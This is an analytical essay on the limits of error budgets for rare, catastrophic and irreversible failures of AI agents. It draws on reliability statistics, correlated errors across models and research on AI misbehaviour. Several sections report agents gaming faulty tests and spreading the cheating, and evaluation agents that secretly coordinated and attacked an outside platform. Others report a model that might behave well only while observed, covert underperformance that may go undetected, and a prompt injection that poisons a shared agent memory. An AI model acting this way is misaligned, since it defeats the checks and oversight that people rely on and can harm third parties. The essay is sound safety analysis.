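# Where the error budget analogy breaks for catastrophic and irreversible AI failures

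## How an error budget works and what it takes for granted

An error budget is the amount of failure a software team allows itself in a set period. While some of it remains, the team may take risks, such as releasing new features. Once the team has used it up, it stops taking those risks until the budget recovers. The idea comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), a practice that began at Google for running large software services by measured reliability targets. In 2026 several groups applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Can the same rule work for an AI developer, whose worst failures may be nothing like a web page failing to load?

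### The arithmetic

Everything starts from a ratio: good events divided by all events. For a web service an event is usually one request. A service level objective (SLO) is the target for that ratio over a set period, such as 99.9% of requests in a month, and the error budget is whatever the target leaves over:

error budget = (1 − SLO) × number of events

*Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on SRE, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and aims to serve 99.99% of them successfully. The service can return errors for the other 0.01%, or 250 requests a day, and still meet its target. An outage that causes 125 errors uses half the day's budget.

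An error budget allows some errors for three reasons. First, someone whose phone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable, and Google measured the background error rate of internet providers at between 0.01% and 1%. Second, each further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the step before. For a service that earns $1 million, going from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth about $900, so the work isn't worth doing if it costs more than that. Third, as Google's *Implementing SLOs* points out, a team that wanted to keep a perfect service perfect could never update it, because change is the largest source of outages.

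In *Tenets of SRE*, Sloss (2017) attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes and concludes that 100% is the wrong reliability target for "basically everything". He names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. He doesn't explain why, but the reasons above suggest that a pacemaker is different because a missed heartbeat isn't masked by other faults, the way a bad wifi connection can mask a website outage, and the patient can't retry.

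### Spending, freezing and refilling

Companies tend to judge developers by how fast they ship and reliability engineers by how rarely the service breaks, so each group has reason to get in the other's way. Once both agree on an error budget, they can check how much is left instead of arguing. Sloss writes that a team may spend its budget on anything as long as it doesn't overspend, and that an outage becomes "an expected part of the process of innovation".

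A written policy sets out what happens when the budget runs out. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a game service with a 99.9% target that receives one million requests in four weeks, which gives it a budget of 1,000 errors. If the service has exceeded its budget over the previous four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the most urgent bugs, until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must hold a postmortem, an inquiry into what went wrong and how to fix it.

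Google Cloud (2018) warns that when developers keep building during a freeze, unreleased changes pile up, and a series of broken releases almost inevitably follows once the freeze lifts.

A spent error budget eventually refills in full, whether the team measures it over a calendar period or a rolling window. With a calendar period, the full allowance returns on the first day of the new month or quarter. With a rolling window, the team counts failures over, say, the last four weeks, and each failure drops out of the count when it is 28 days old. Google finds the rolling window closer to what users experience, since users still remember a large outage on the 31st when the new month starts the next day.

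Jeffrey Snover, an engineer at Google, says in the Google podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that with an error budget, you go as fast as you want until you have incurred a set amount of loss, then you stop and reset.

### From web requests to AI agents

Suppose a company's AI agents make one million decisions a month, such as which record to fetch, how to fill in a form, or which setting to change. The company sets a 99.9% target, so its error budget is 1,000 wrong decisions a month. The agents get 200 decisions wrong in the first week. On the ninth of the month, somebody edits their instructions, and the agents misread the dates on 300 forms before anyone reverts the edit. Half the budget is now gone, with three weeks left. Because the bad edit used 30% of the budget, the company holds a postmortem. It also postpones giving the agents a new tool. On the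 first of the next month, the budget resets to 1,000.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, turn this into a general rule for companies that run agents. Their formula is the familiar one, with decisions in place of requests:

B = (1 − SLO) × N, where N is the number of decisions

They change what the budget is for, and what spends it. Alongside conventional failures they count policy breaches, cost overruns, scope violations (an agent acting outside the job it has) and hallucinated actions, which rest on something the model made up. And where a web team uses the remaining budget to decide about releases, they use it to set how much the agents may do alone:

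a(t) = g(B remaining at time t)

Here a is the level of autonomy, and g is any function that never falls as the remaining budget rises. The company widens the agents' scope while plenty of the budget remains, moves decisions back towards human review as the budget runs down, and stops widening the scope when the budget is gone. In the invented company, the agents might change settings unaided when the budget has 800 failures left and need a person's approval when it has 100 left. Telukunta and colleagues leave the shape of g to the company, but argue that autonomy should be "earned against a measured error budget rather than granted by approval memo".

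That seems an improvement on the memo. But every event in B has the same weight. An agent that sends a patient's medical file to a stranger reduces the remaining budget by one failure, and so does an agent that writes a date in the wrong format. Telukunta and colleagues also want controls that operate outside the budget calculation, namely human approval for high-consequence actions, kill switches, and alerts that go straight to an accountable executive.

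Error budgets for agents have also moved from papers into software. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) announced open-source software for controlling agents, and one of its seven packages provides SLOs and error budgets. Here too, the budget is one of several controls, including a policy engine that checks each action before the agent carries it out.

A variant tries to deal with the medical file. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, proposes a "failure budget" that depends on what the AI system is for. Bajaj sorts uses into four risk classes, each with its own limit on failures per 1,000 requests:

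| Risk class | Limit per 1,000 requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-critical | 1 | Credit decisions, medical triage |
| Customer-facing | 5 | Customer service chatbot |
| Internal productivity | 20 | Document summaries |
| Experimental | 100 | Research prototypes |

Each failure then gets a weight of 3 if it is critical, 2 if high-severity, 1 if medium and 0.5 if low. To find how much of the budget a system has used, the company adds up the weights, divides by the number of requests in thousands, and compares the result with the limit. Bajaj wants the legal, compliance, product and engineering teams to agree on the class before anyone picks a model, which is sensible because a team that already prefers a model will be tempted to choose a lenient class for it.

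If all one million of the invented fleet's decisions were in the strictest class, the company would have a budget of 1,000 points a month. A critical failure uses 3 points, so the company could have 333 critical failures in a month, in credit decisions or medical triage, and still be within budget. The weights let a team rank everyday failures sensibly, but the worst failure on the scale counts only six times as much as the mildest.

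*Beyond Code Generation* (2026) moves further away from counting failures. In its scheme, a company picks whichever plan for an agent has the highest expected value after subtracting the money it costs, the human attention it takes up and the expected loss from failure, each with a weight that the company chooses. The risks considered include reversibility, "blast radius" (how far the damage spreads) and use of the error budget. This better describes what a careful company should care about, but it requires an estimate of losses that haven't happened yet, which a tally of past failures may not supply.

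### Where the budget works

A simple error budget works for many of the mistakes AI agents make. An agent may return an answer in the wrong format, which the receiving program rejects. A lookup may fail, and the agent tries again. A summary may leave out the main point until a reader notices and someone rewrites it. These failures are frequent, about equally serious, and fixable in a few minutes.

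Failures are also frequent enough for the company to distinguish a real change from chance variation. If the fleet fails 1,000 times in an average month and the failures are independent, most months will fall within about 60 of that figure. After a month with 1,200 failures, the company can therefore conclude that something has changed and look for the cause.

A budget also helps a team choose what to fix. Google gives the example of a service with a budget of 109,897 errors over four weeks. A bad release causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget, before the team reverts it. A failed database server causes 72,000, or 65%, but it has failed only once in five years, while bad releases come two or three times a year. On average the releases use up about twice as much of the budget, so the team should work on releases first.

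This reasoning is sound because both problems consist of failed requests, which a team can add up. Google's engineers knew that not everything adds up this way. In *Embracing Risk*, they compare two faults in an app that stores contacts. In one, profile pictures sometimes fail to appear. In the other, the app shows a user's private contacts to somebody else, and they would consider it right to take the whole service down while fixing it. Google engineers now write of "error budgets of zero" for some losses in an article for USENIX, a computing association.

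Narayanan (2026) raises the same worry about agents in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, objecting that a single success metric doesn't show whether the severity of an agent's errors is bounded. Two fleets of agents can both score 99.9% even if one only garbles dates and the other occasionally empties a bank account.

### What it takes for granted

Behind the arithmetic and the freeze stand six assumptions:

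- Failures happen often enough that a team can learn their rate by counting them.
- Failures are similar in size, so that any one of them can stand for any other in the count.
- Failures are independent, so that one does not bring on the next and many do not share a cause.
- Failures come from a stable system, so that last month's record describes the system now running.
- People can recover from each failure, by a retry, a rollback or a repair.
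- The allowance refills, and the new period really does start afresh.

Web services routinely violate some of these assumptions. An outage is thousands of failures with one cause, and every release changes the system. The budget still works because the other assumptions hold. Each failure in the burst is small, the pages load again, and the team gets another month to do better. Showing that AI agents break one assumption is therefore not enough, and we need to know which assumptions they break together.

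That depends on the kind of failure, and talk of "severe" AI failures tends to run three kinds together. (Independence and stability concern how failures arise rather than how bad they are, so either can give way in any of the three.)

A catastrophic failure does far more harm than the ordinary failures a team counts alongside it, but it can be reversible. If the invented fleet wired a year's revenue to the wrong accounts, for example, the bank might recover all of it. Catastrophic failures violate the assumption that all failures do similar amounts of harm. Because they are rare, they usually also violate the assumption that a team can learn their rate by counting them.

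An irreversible failure causes a loss, large or small, that nobody can undo. For example, an agent might delete the only copy of a customer's wedding photographs. This loss is small by the company's standards, and such losses might even happen often enough for the company to count them quite accurately. But an error budget assumes that losses can be recovered, and its monthly refill depends on that assumption. Here the refill restores the company's allowance of 1,000 failures without restoring the customer's photographs.

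An existential failure kills humanity or permanently removes its control of its future, leaving nobody able to correct it. The error budget's assumptions about size, frequency, recovery and refill all fail in this case, because humanity can't try again and the allowance can't be renewed the next month.

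## Failures too rare and too large to count

Suppose that each decision in the invented fleet carries, besides its chance of an ordinary mistake, a 1 in 100 million chance of a catastrophe, such as emptying every customer's account. The fleet makes 12 million decisions a year. If one decision has no bearing on the next, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^12,000,000 ≈ 11%

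Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 70%. Few boards would knowingly accept that. But about eight years in nine pass without a catastrophe, and in those years the error budget looks the same as it would if the danger didn't exist. When a catastrophe does happen, it counts as only one of that month's 1,000 allowed failures.

### How long a clean record has to be

The company could try to measure the danger by waiting. Call the chance of catastrophe per decision p. The chance that n decisions in a row pass without one is (1 − p)^n. At the usual standard of 95% confidence, the company can rule out any p so high that a clean run of this length would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The borderline value solves

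(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p the left side is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is almost exactly 0.05. So pn is about 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After one clean year n is 12 million, so the company can rule out only rates above 1 in 4 million. A fleet with a rate of 1 in 4 million would average three catastrophes a year. Ruling out rates above 1 in 100 million would take 300 million clean decisions, or 25 years.

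And the fleet would probably fail the test. If its true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100 million, it has a 5% chance of getting through 300 million decisions without a failure. To have a 90% chance, its failure rate would need to be nearly thirty times lower than the one the company is trying to prove.

Aircraft engineers faced the same problem decades ago, because a common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take about 1.1 million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side.

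Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that if a program runs for some time without failing, someone with no prior opinion of it should give it even odds of running that long again without failure. One failure-free year therefore gives the fleet even odds of a second. An observer can justify more confidence than that only by having more before the test. Someone who concludes that the program will typically run a thousand times longer than the test before failing must have more or less believed it from the start.

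Engineers can also calculate a failure rate from the design instead of waiting for failures, but the result can be badly wrong. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to finding hazards in complex systems, gives the example of a lithium-ion aircraft battery. Its maker had calculated that the cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

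Simulation seems to be a better way to test enough decisions. If a simulated decision takes ten seconds, 10,000 copies of an agent can make 300 million decisions in three and a half days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which revisits their earlier paper, accept that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. They think the doubt then shifts to whether the simulated world is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a wrong one. This matters for catastrophes because a test in a simulated company with no backup server can't show whether an agent would delete the backups, however many decisions it makes.

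Some safety engineers object to the whole calculation. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that random failure rates suit hardware parts, which break down at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of design flaws and keeps failing in the same way until somebody changes the design. Butler and Finelli agree that software doesn't wear out, but they point out that its errors are unpredictable because its inputs are. That defence of failure rates seems right, but it makes the rate depend on both the software and its inputs, so a company that moves its agents from invoices to payroll can't assume that the old rate still holds.

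Counting still works for some serious harms. Suppose that a company's driverless taxis cover 270 million miles, and that human drivers would have had one injury crash per million miles on the same roads. Human drivers would then have had about 270 crashes, give or take 16 by chance. If the taxis crash 82% less often, they have 49, a difference too large to be due to chance. But if a kind of accident happens only once in a billion miles, the taxis would have a 76% chance of driving the whole 270 million miles without one.

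### When a few failures do most of the harm

Rarity is a bigger problem when losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme events make up much of the total. *Tail Events and Black Swans*, part of an AI safety textbook, contrasts shark attacks with forest fires. A shark can't usually attack many people at once, so even the deadliest attack adds little to the total. Fire spreads from tree to tree, so a few fires may account for most of the forest burned.

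A simple model of a heavy tail is the Pareto distribution. In it, the chance that a loss is larger than x is

P(loss > x) = (m/x)^a

where m is the smallest possible loss and a, the tail exponent, sets how fast large losses thin out. With a = 1.1, a tenfold increase in x makes a larger loss about 13 times as rare, so the big losses nearly make up in size what they lack in number. With a = 3 it makes a larger loss 1,000 times as rare, and the big losses hardly matter. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* derives the share of the total that falls in the largest fraction f of events. In terms of a, which has to be above 1, it is

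share = f^((a − 1)/a)

Suppose each of the fleet's 1,000 monthly failures costs at least $100. The two exponents then give very different companies:

| | a = 1.1 | a = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all loss in the worst 1% of failures | 66% | 5% |
| Median failure | $188 | $126 |
| Average failure | $1,100 | $150 |
| Rough size of the worst failure in a month | $53,000 | $1,000 |
| Rough size of the worst failure in ten years | $4.1 million | $4,900 |

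(For the worst failure in a month, the table gives the loss that one failure in 1,000 exceeds, and for ten years, the loss that one in 120,000 exceeds.)

The typical failure is small in both companies, and both error budgets show 1,000 failures. But in the company with the heavy tail, the worst failure on record keeps growing over time, so the average loss to date poorly predicts next year's. With an exponent of 1 or less, the distribution has no finite average. *Power laws* fits exponents in that range to wars (0.8) and solar flares (0.83), but also warns that many skewed datasets follow other distributions. Forest fires, for instance, may follow a power law only up to a certain size.

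Whether a fleet of AI agents can cause failures too rare and too large to count depends on what the agents can reach. An agent that enters a wrong date on a form spoils only that form, but one that can change a setting on every machine, or pay out of the company's main account, can do damage on any scale up to the whole business. The company can limit some of this risk by restricting what agents can do. For example, a cap of $10,000 on each transfer rules out the largest losses from payments, as long as the agent can't make a thousand transfers.

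### Fixing failures as they appear

Most software teams improve a system by fixing whatever went wrong last. Suppose the company eliminates the smallest 99% of its failures this way, leaving ten a month instead of 1,000. This removes about 95% of its expected loss if the tail exponent is 3, but only about a third if the exponent is 1.1. In both cases, 99% of its error budget is now unused, and under the rule that Telukunta and colleagues propose, that surplus is a reason to give the agents more autonomy.

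If the company waits for big failures to appear before fixing them, it may wait a very long time, because common faults appear first and each later one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini tracked the testing of a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time the system could then run before failing again. By the 130th, it was 70 times. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Any repair may also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except another long run without failure.

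Rare failures also tend to need an unusual combination of circumstances, and a large system has many possible combinations. For example, there are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six parts from a system of a hundred. Fixing one bad combination does not fix the others.

This argument can't be right about all software, because the big technology companies have built very useful products by shipping bugs and then fixing them. This works partly because most of their bugs do little harm. A fix can also prevent failures other than the one that prompted it, and Google tells people writing postmortems to look for changes that would prevent a whole class of incidents. Whether fixing small failures prevents large ones depends on whether they share causes. If an agent sometimes misreads the decimal point in a payment, it may lose $100 on most occasions and $10 million on one, and a company that fixes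 the error after a small loss also prevents the large one. But if the $10 million loss has a separate cause, years of fixing small errors won't prevent it.

### Google's budgets of zero

Google's engineers don't want to budget for some losses, such as the exposure of users' private contacts. Their SRE book already noted that a steady low rate of errors and an occasional full outage can produce the same number of errors but affect a business very differently.

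Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024) write in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article, that error budgets suited simple web services, but that Google's products today need "error budgets of zero" for losses that must never occur. They list privacy breaches, data loss and failures to comply with regulations. Treynor Sloss had earlier rejected 100% as a reliability target.

A team can't spend an error budget of zero, so it can't use the budget to decide how much risk to take. The budget also looks the same every day until the first loss, whether the system is sound or a week from disaster. A clean record can't prove that the failure rate is zero, because the upper bound of 3/n stays above zero however large n gets. In practice, then, a zero budget is a record of what the company has decided to prevent, and the company still needs some way to find out how close it is to failing. Falzone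 and Treynor Sloss admit that learning from past failures doesn't necessarily help with something that has never happened, and that Google's efforts to prevent failures have also deprived it of data.

### Looking for the danger before the loss

A disaster that happens once in twenty years may have warning signs that appear every month, and a company can count those. Google has turned to a method based on this idea, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by Nancy Leveson of MIT. Engineers use it to find hazard states, which are conditions of the whole system that will lead to a loss if circumstances worsen. A system can stay in a hazard state for a long time before a loss occurs.

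The analysts first draw the system as a set of controllers, with the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. For every action, they ask when it would be unsafe to leave it out, do it wrongly, do it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Then they work out how each unsafe case could arise.

STPA also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Leveson and Thomas describe a Navy pilot who, on a planned test, aimed at the aircraft ahead and tried to fire a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's path, so the software did what it was designed to do and fired a better-placed missile, which was live. An error budget for the fleet counts wrong decisions, so it would miss a catastrophe produced by a series of individually correct ones.

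Falzone and Treynor Sloss illustrate hazard states with an outage that they date to 2021. Google gives its internal services quotas of computing resources, and an automatic tool trims the quota of any service that consistently uses less than its share. The tool received figures that were far too low for a critical service, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Google delayed such cuts for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but the system sent no alert that a cut was pending. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and the service went down.

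*Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* (Holthaus) describes what looks like the same outage and adds that there were signs of the coming cut for 30 days, but no engineer was monitoring them. It may also be the December 2020 outage that took down Gmail and YouTube, which Google blamed on its system for identifying users (Bergen and Grant, 2020, *Google blames Gmail, YouTube outage on error in user ID system*). According to Google's explanation, quoted in SecurityWeek's *Google Issues Post Mortem on Gmail, YouTube Outage*, leftover parts of an old quota system reported the user ID service's usage as zero after a change in October. When a grace period ran out, the automatic system cut the quota, and the outage lasted 47 minutes. Either the 2021 date is a mistake or Google had two very similar outages.

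During those weeks the pending cut caused no failed requests, so it used none of the service's error budget. Someone checking for pending cuts would have had plenty of time to cancel it. The invented company could run a similar check. It is in a hazard state whenever its agents can delete customer records while the nightly backup isn't working, and it can check for this every morning and record how often it happens.

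Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis took only engineer-weeks, and that together the analyses found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before any caused an outage. This seems to me a real gain for Google. Getting people to use the method is harder. According to Holthaus, most of the engineers who attended Google's STPA workshop never tried it on their own systems.

Counting hazard states gives the company much less information about how likely a disaster is. Suppose the backup fails ten times a year, and none of the 30 failures in three years has led to a loss. By the rule of three, the company can rule out a loss rate above 1 in 10 failures, or one loss a year. But it could have worked out the same yearly limit from three years without a loss, without counting the failures. To set a tighter limit, it has to know something about how a failed backup leads to lost data, such as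 how often agents delete records and how quickly somebody notices.

And the company can only count the hazard states it has thought of. Google had weeks of warning before its quota outage but missed it because nobody was looking. Other disasters have no warning period. An agent might receive unlimited permission to pay suppliers at nine in the morning and send the year's revenue to the wrong account by ten. An STPA analyst would call that permission a hazard state, but someone would have had to ask about it before it was granted.

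## Failures that are linked, deliberate or new

The calculations so far have assumed that decisions are independent of one another. Suppose the invented company runs 1,000 agents, and each breaks down on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. On average, one agent is down each day. The worst day in ten years probably has about six down, and the chance of losing all 1,000 on a given day is 1 in 10^3000. Now suppose the agents are copies of one model with the same instructions, and anything that breaks one breaks them all. The average is still one breakdown a day, but about once every 2.7 years the company has no working agents.

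Both fleets use the same amount of error budget over a long enough period, but over a short one the copies usually look safer, even though they are the more dangerous fleet. They have no breakdowns in 97% of months, while the independent agents have about 30 every month.

### Three safeguards with one weakness

AI developers often rely on defence in depth, which means having several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains that stacking safeguards can dramatically cut the chance of failure if each would be enough on its own. If the company has three safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous actions, and the misses are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three (0.01³).

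Reliability engineers correct this sum with a beta factor, β, which is the share of each part's failures that come from a cause that takes out the whole group. If p is the chance that one safeguard fails and a tenth of its failures have a shared cause, then

P(all three fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)³ = 0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

The three safeguards then fail together once in a thousand times, nearly always because of the shared cause. A fourth safeguard with the same weakness would make almost no difference. Even with a β of 1%, the three fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical β of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and a higher one when the parts share their surroundings, design or maintenance. Three safeguards built on one language model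 share most of their design.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The company could buy its safeguards from different AI developers, but this helps less the more often those developers' models are wrong about the same things.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

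The 33% baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how you expect independent models to behave, and on which models and questions you pick. The choice of baseline also matters in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, so some of that correlation would exist even if the models had nothing in common.

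Models still share more errors than chance predicts when the baseline is stricter. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and compared how often each pair made the same mistake on a question with how often other models made it. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the most agreement possible, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.17 and the pairs that wrote least alike scored 0.09. Picking models that write differently therefore roughly halves the excess agreement but doesn't remove it.

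Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

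k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, that comes to 2.2. Adding more judges can never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share, but Kohli found that item difficulty explained only a small part of the effect. Results are similar in *SynthAVE* (2026), where 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 votes, and in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), where ten copies of one model were worth about 1.4 forecasters.

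Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, convert Kohli's result into a beta factor of about 0.46. The engineering standard they compare it with gives a range of 0.005 to 0.05 for safety electronics of diverse design. With a beta factor of 0.46, the company's three safeguards would fail together about once in 220 times. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat their figure as a rough guide, since Kohli's judges weren't auditing anything and 0.46 is the highest value that fits the data.

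Programs written independently can still fail together, whether people or AI agents write them. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million test inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected by chance. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing the circle that passes through three points when the task needed the smallest circle that contains them.

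Diversity still helped. When Ron and colleagues grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting removed the mistakes that one program made alone, and most of the remaining failures came from a mistake that many programs shared.

The company might also use one model to write code, review it and test it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that the security flaws a model tends to write are also the ones it tends to overlook in review and leave out of its tests. The company would then see three clean results that had all missed the same flaw.

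### Failures that spread

Agents that share a weakness may still fail at different times. When they can read each other's work, one agent's failure can cause another's.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents were instructed not to cheat the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't do the task as written. Even so, 7% of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, where they could see their teammates' submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

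These figures come from one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and results for other models varied widely. With another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Cheating can spread between agents even when reviewers catch it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated too. An error budget counts each rejected cheat as a single failure, even though about a third of them led to another.

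Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. The planted cheater can't explain all of this, because its six neighbours made up only 2% of the network. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%, and none of the agents cheated when they moved on to a second problem. These experiments all used programming problems with one broken test, and in most of them Vaid supplied the first cheat. Still, they show that a failure rate measured on agents working alone can be badly wrong for the same agents in a team.

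Telukunta and colleagues suggest tracking k, the average number of further failures that each failure sets off. If k is below 1, a single failure leads on average to 1/(1 − k) failures, counting itself, which is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is above 1, one failure can spread through the whole fleet. They want companies to keep k below 1 even under the worst load, for example by dividing the agents into isolated groups.

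Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents should have had no contact with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Some details may be wrong because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used often unreliable AI agents to help read the enormous transcripts.

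The 700 failures were linked. A mistake in the evaluation gave many of the agents impossible tasks, and so a common reason to cheat. The agents found each other through a service they all used, then divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. If the invented company counted each attacking agent as one failure, it would still have 300 failures left in its monthly budget.

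### Failures that somebody is looking for

A flaw that affects 1 input in 100,000 would spoil about ten of the fleet's million decisions a month. That is 1% of the error budget, and the company might sensibly leave it alone. But suppose an attacker tries a million inputs at random. The chance of finding the flaw is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 99.995%

and the attacker has an even chance of finding it within about 69,000 attempts. After that, the attacker can use it every time. The failure rate for ordinary customers is still 1 in 100,000, and the failure rate for the attacker is close to 100%.

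Attackers rarely need to search at random. A lock with five dials has 100,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right number, a thief needs at most 50 tries. An attacker gets a similar hint when an AI model's refusals weaken as the attacker rewords a request. AI has also made this kind of search easier. According to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

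Attacks can also spread like any other linked failure. Telukunta and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that reads a document with hidden instructions. The instructions make the agent write false entries into a memory that other agents consult, and those agents then act on the false entries.

An AI might also choose when to fail. A model with goals of its own might behave well while it has little to gain from misbehaving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compares this to trusting someone with ten dollars and then with a billion. Someone who returns your ten dollars may be honest, or may not think ten dollars is worth stealing.

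Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is biding its time. Both an honest model and a patient one would handle small decisions well, so after a million clean ones Bayes' theorem gives

0.1 × 1 / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 10%

The record has taught the company nothing about this danger. (It has still learned that the model is good at filling in forms.)

A company can test a model with fake opportunities to do something terrible, but this works only if the model can't tell that they are fake. By the rule of three, 300 clean tests rule out a misbehaviour rate above 1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and would behave well in those regardless, only the other 30 count, and they rule out only rates above 10%. The company also may not know which tests the model recognised.

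Current models recognise many tests. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported that Apollo Research found more awareness of being tested when it evaluated GPT-6 Astra, and concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether the model was aligned or misaligned. OpenAI wrote that it would probably fail to catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly.

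None of this shows that GPT-6 Astra has bad motives. Tests often look artificial, and a well-meaning model could notice that as easily as a scheming one. A model can also recognise a test and behave exactly as it would have otherwise. But the company can no longer tell from a good result whether the model is well-meaning or scheming.

### When the system changes

A record also goes out of date. Suppose the company measures its budget over a rolling four weeks with a million decisions in them, and its agents have been failing 500 times in that period. It then switches to a new model that fails four times as often. The new fleet is running at twice the allowed rate, but a week later the window still holds three weeks of the old model's results:

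0.75 × 500 + 0.25 × 2,000 = 875

The budget shows 125 failures to spare. It doesn't run out until the tenth day.

The delay is far worse for rare failures. A year without a catastrophe let the company rule out catastrophe rates above 1 in 4 million. If it changes models every two months, each model makes only 2 million decisions before being replaced, and the company can never rule out rates below about 1 in 670,000 from its own record. A new tool or permission can change the rate as much as a new model can.

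In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on superintelligent AI, Yudkowsky makes the related argument that statistical guarantees no longer hold once the conditions of use differ from the conditions of the test. His example is the Mars Observer, a probe NASA lost in 1993 after eleven months in flight. The best guess is that fuel vapour slowly leaked into the feed lines in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could have spun the probe in a centrifuge and tested it in a vacuum chamber, but neither test would have reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky's conclusion goes a little far, since airliners rarely meet exactly the weather they were tested in and seldom crash. How much a difference matters depends on whether it affects how the system fails, and with a new kind of system people may not know that in advance.

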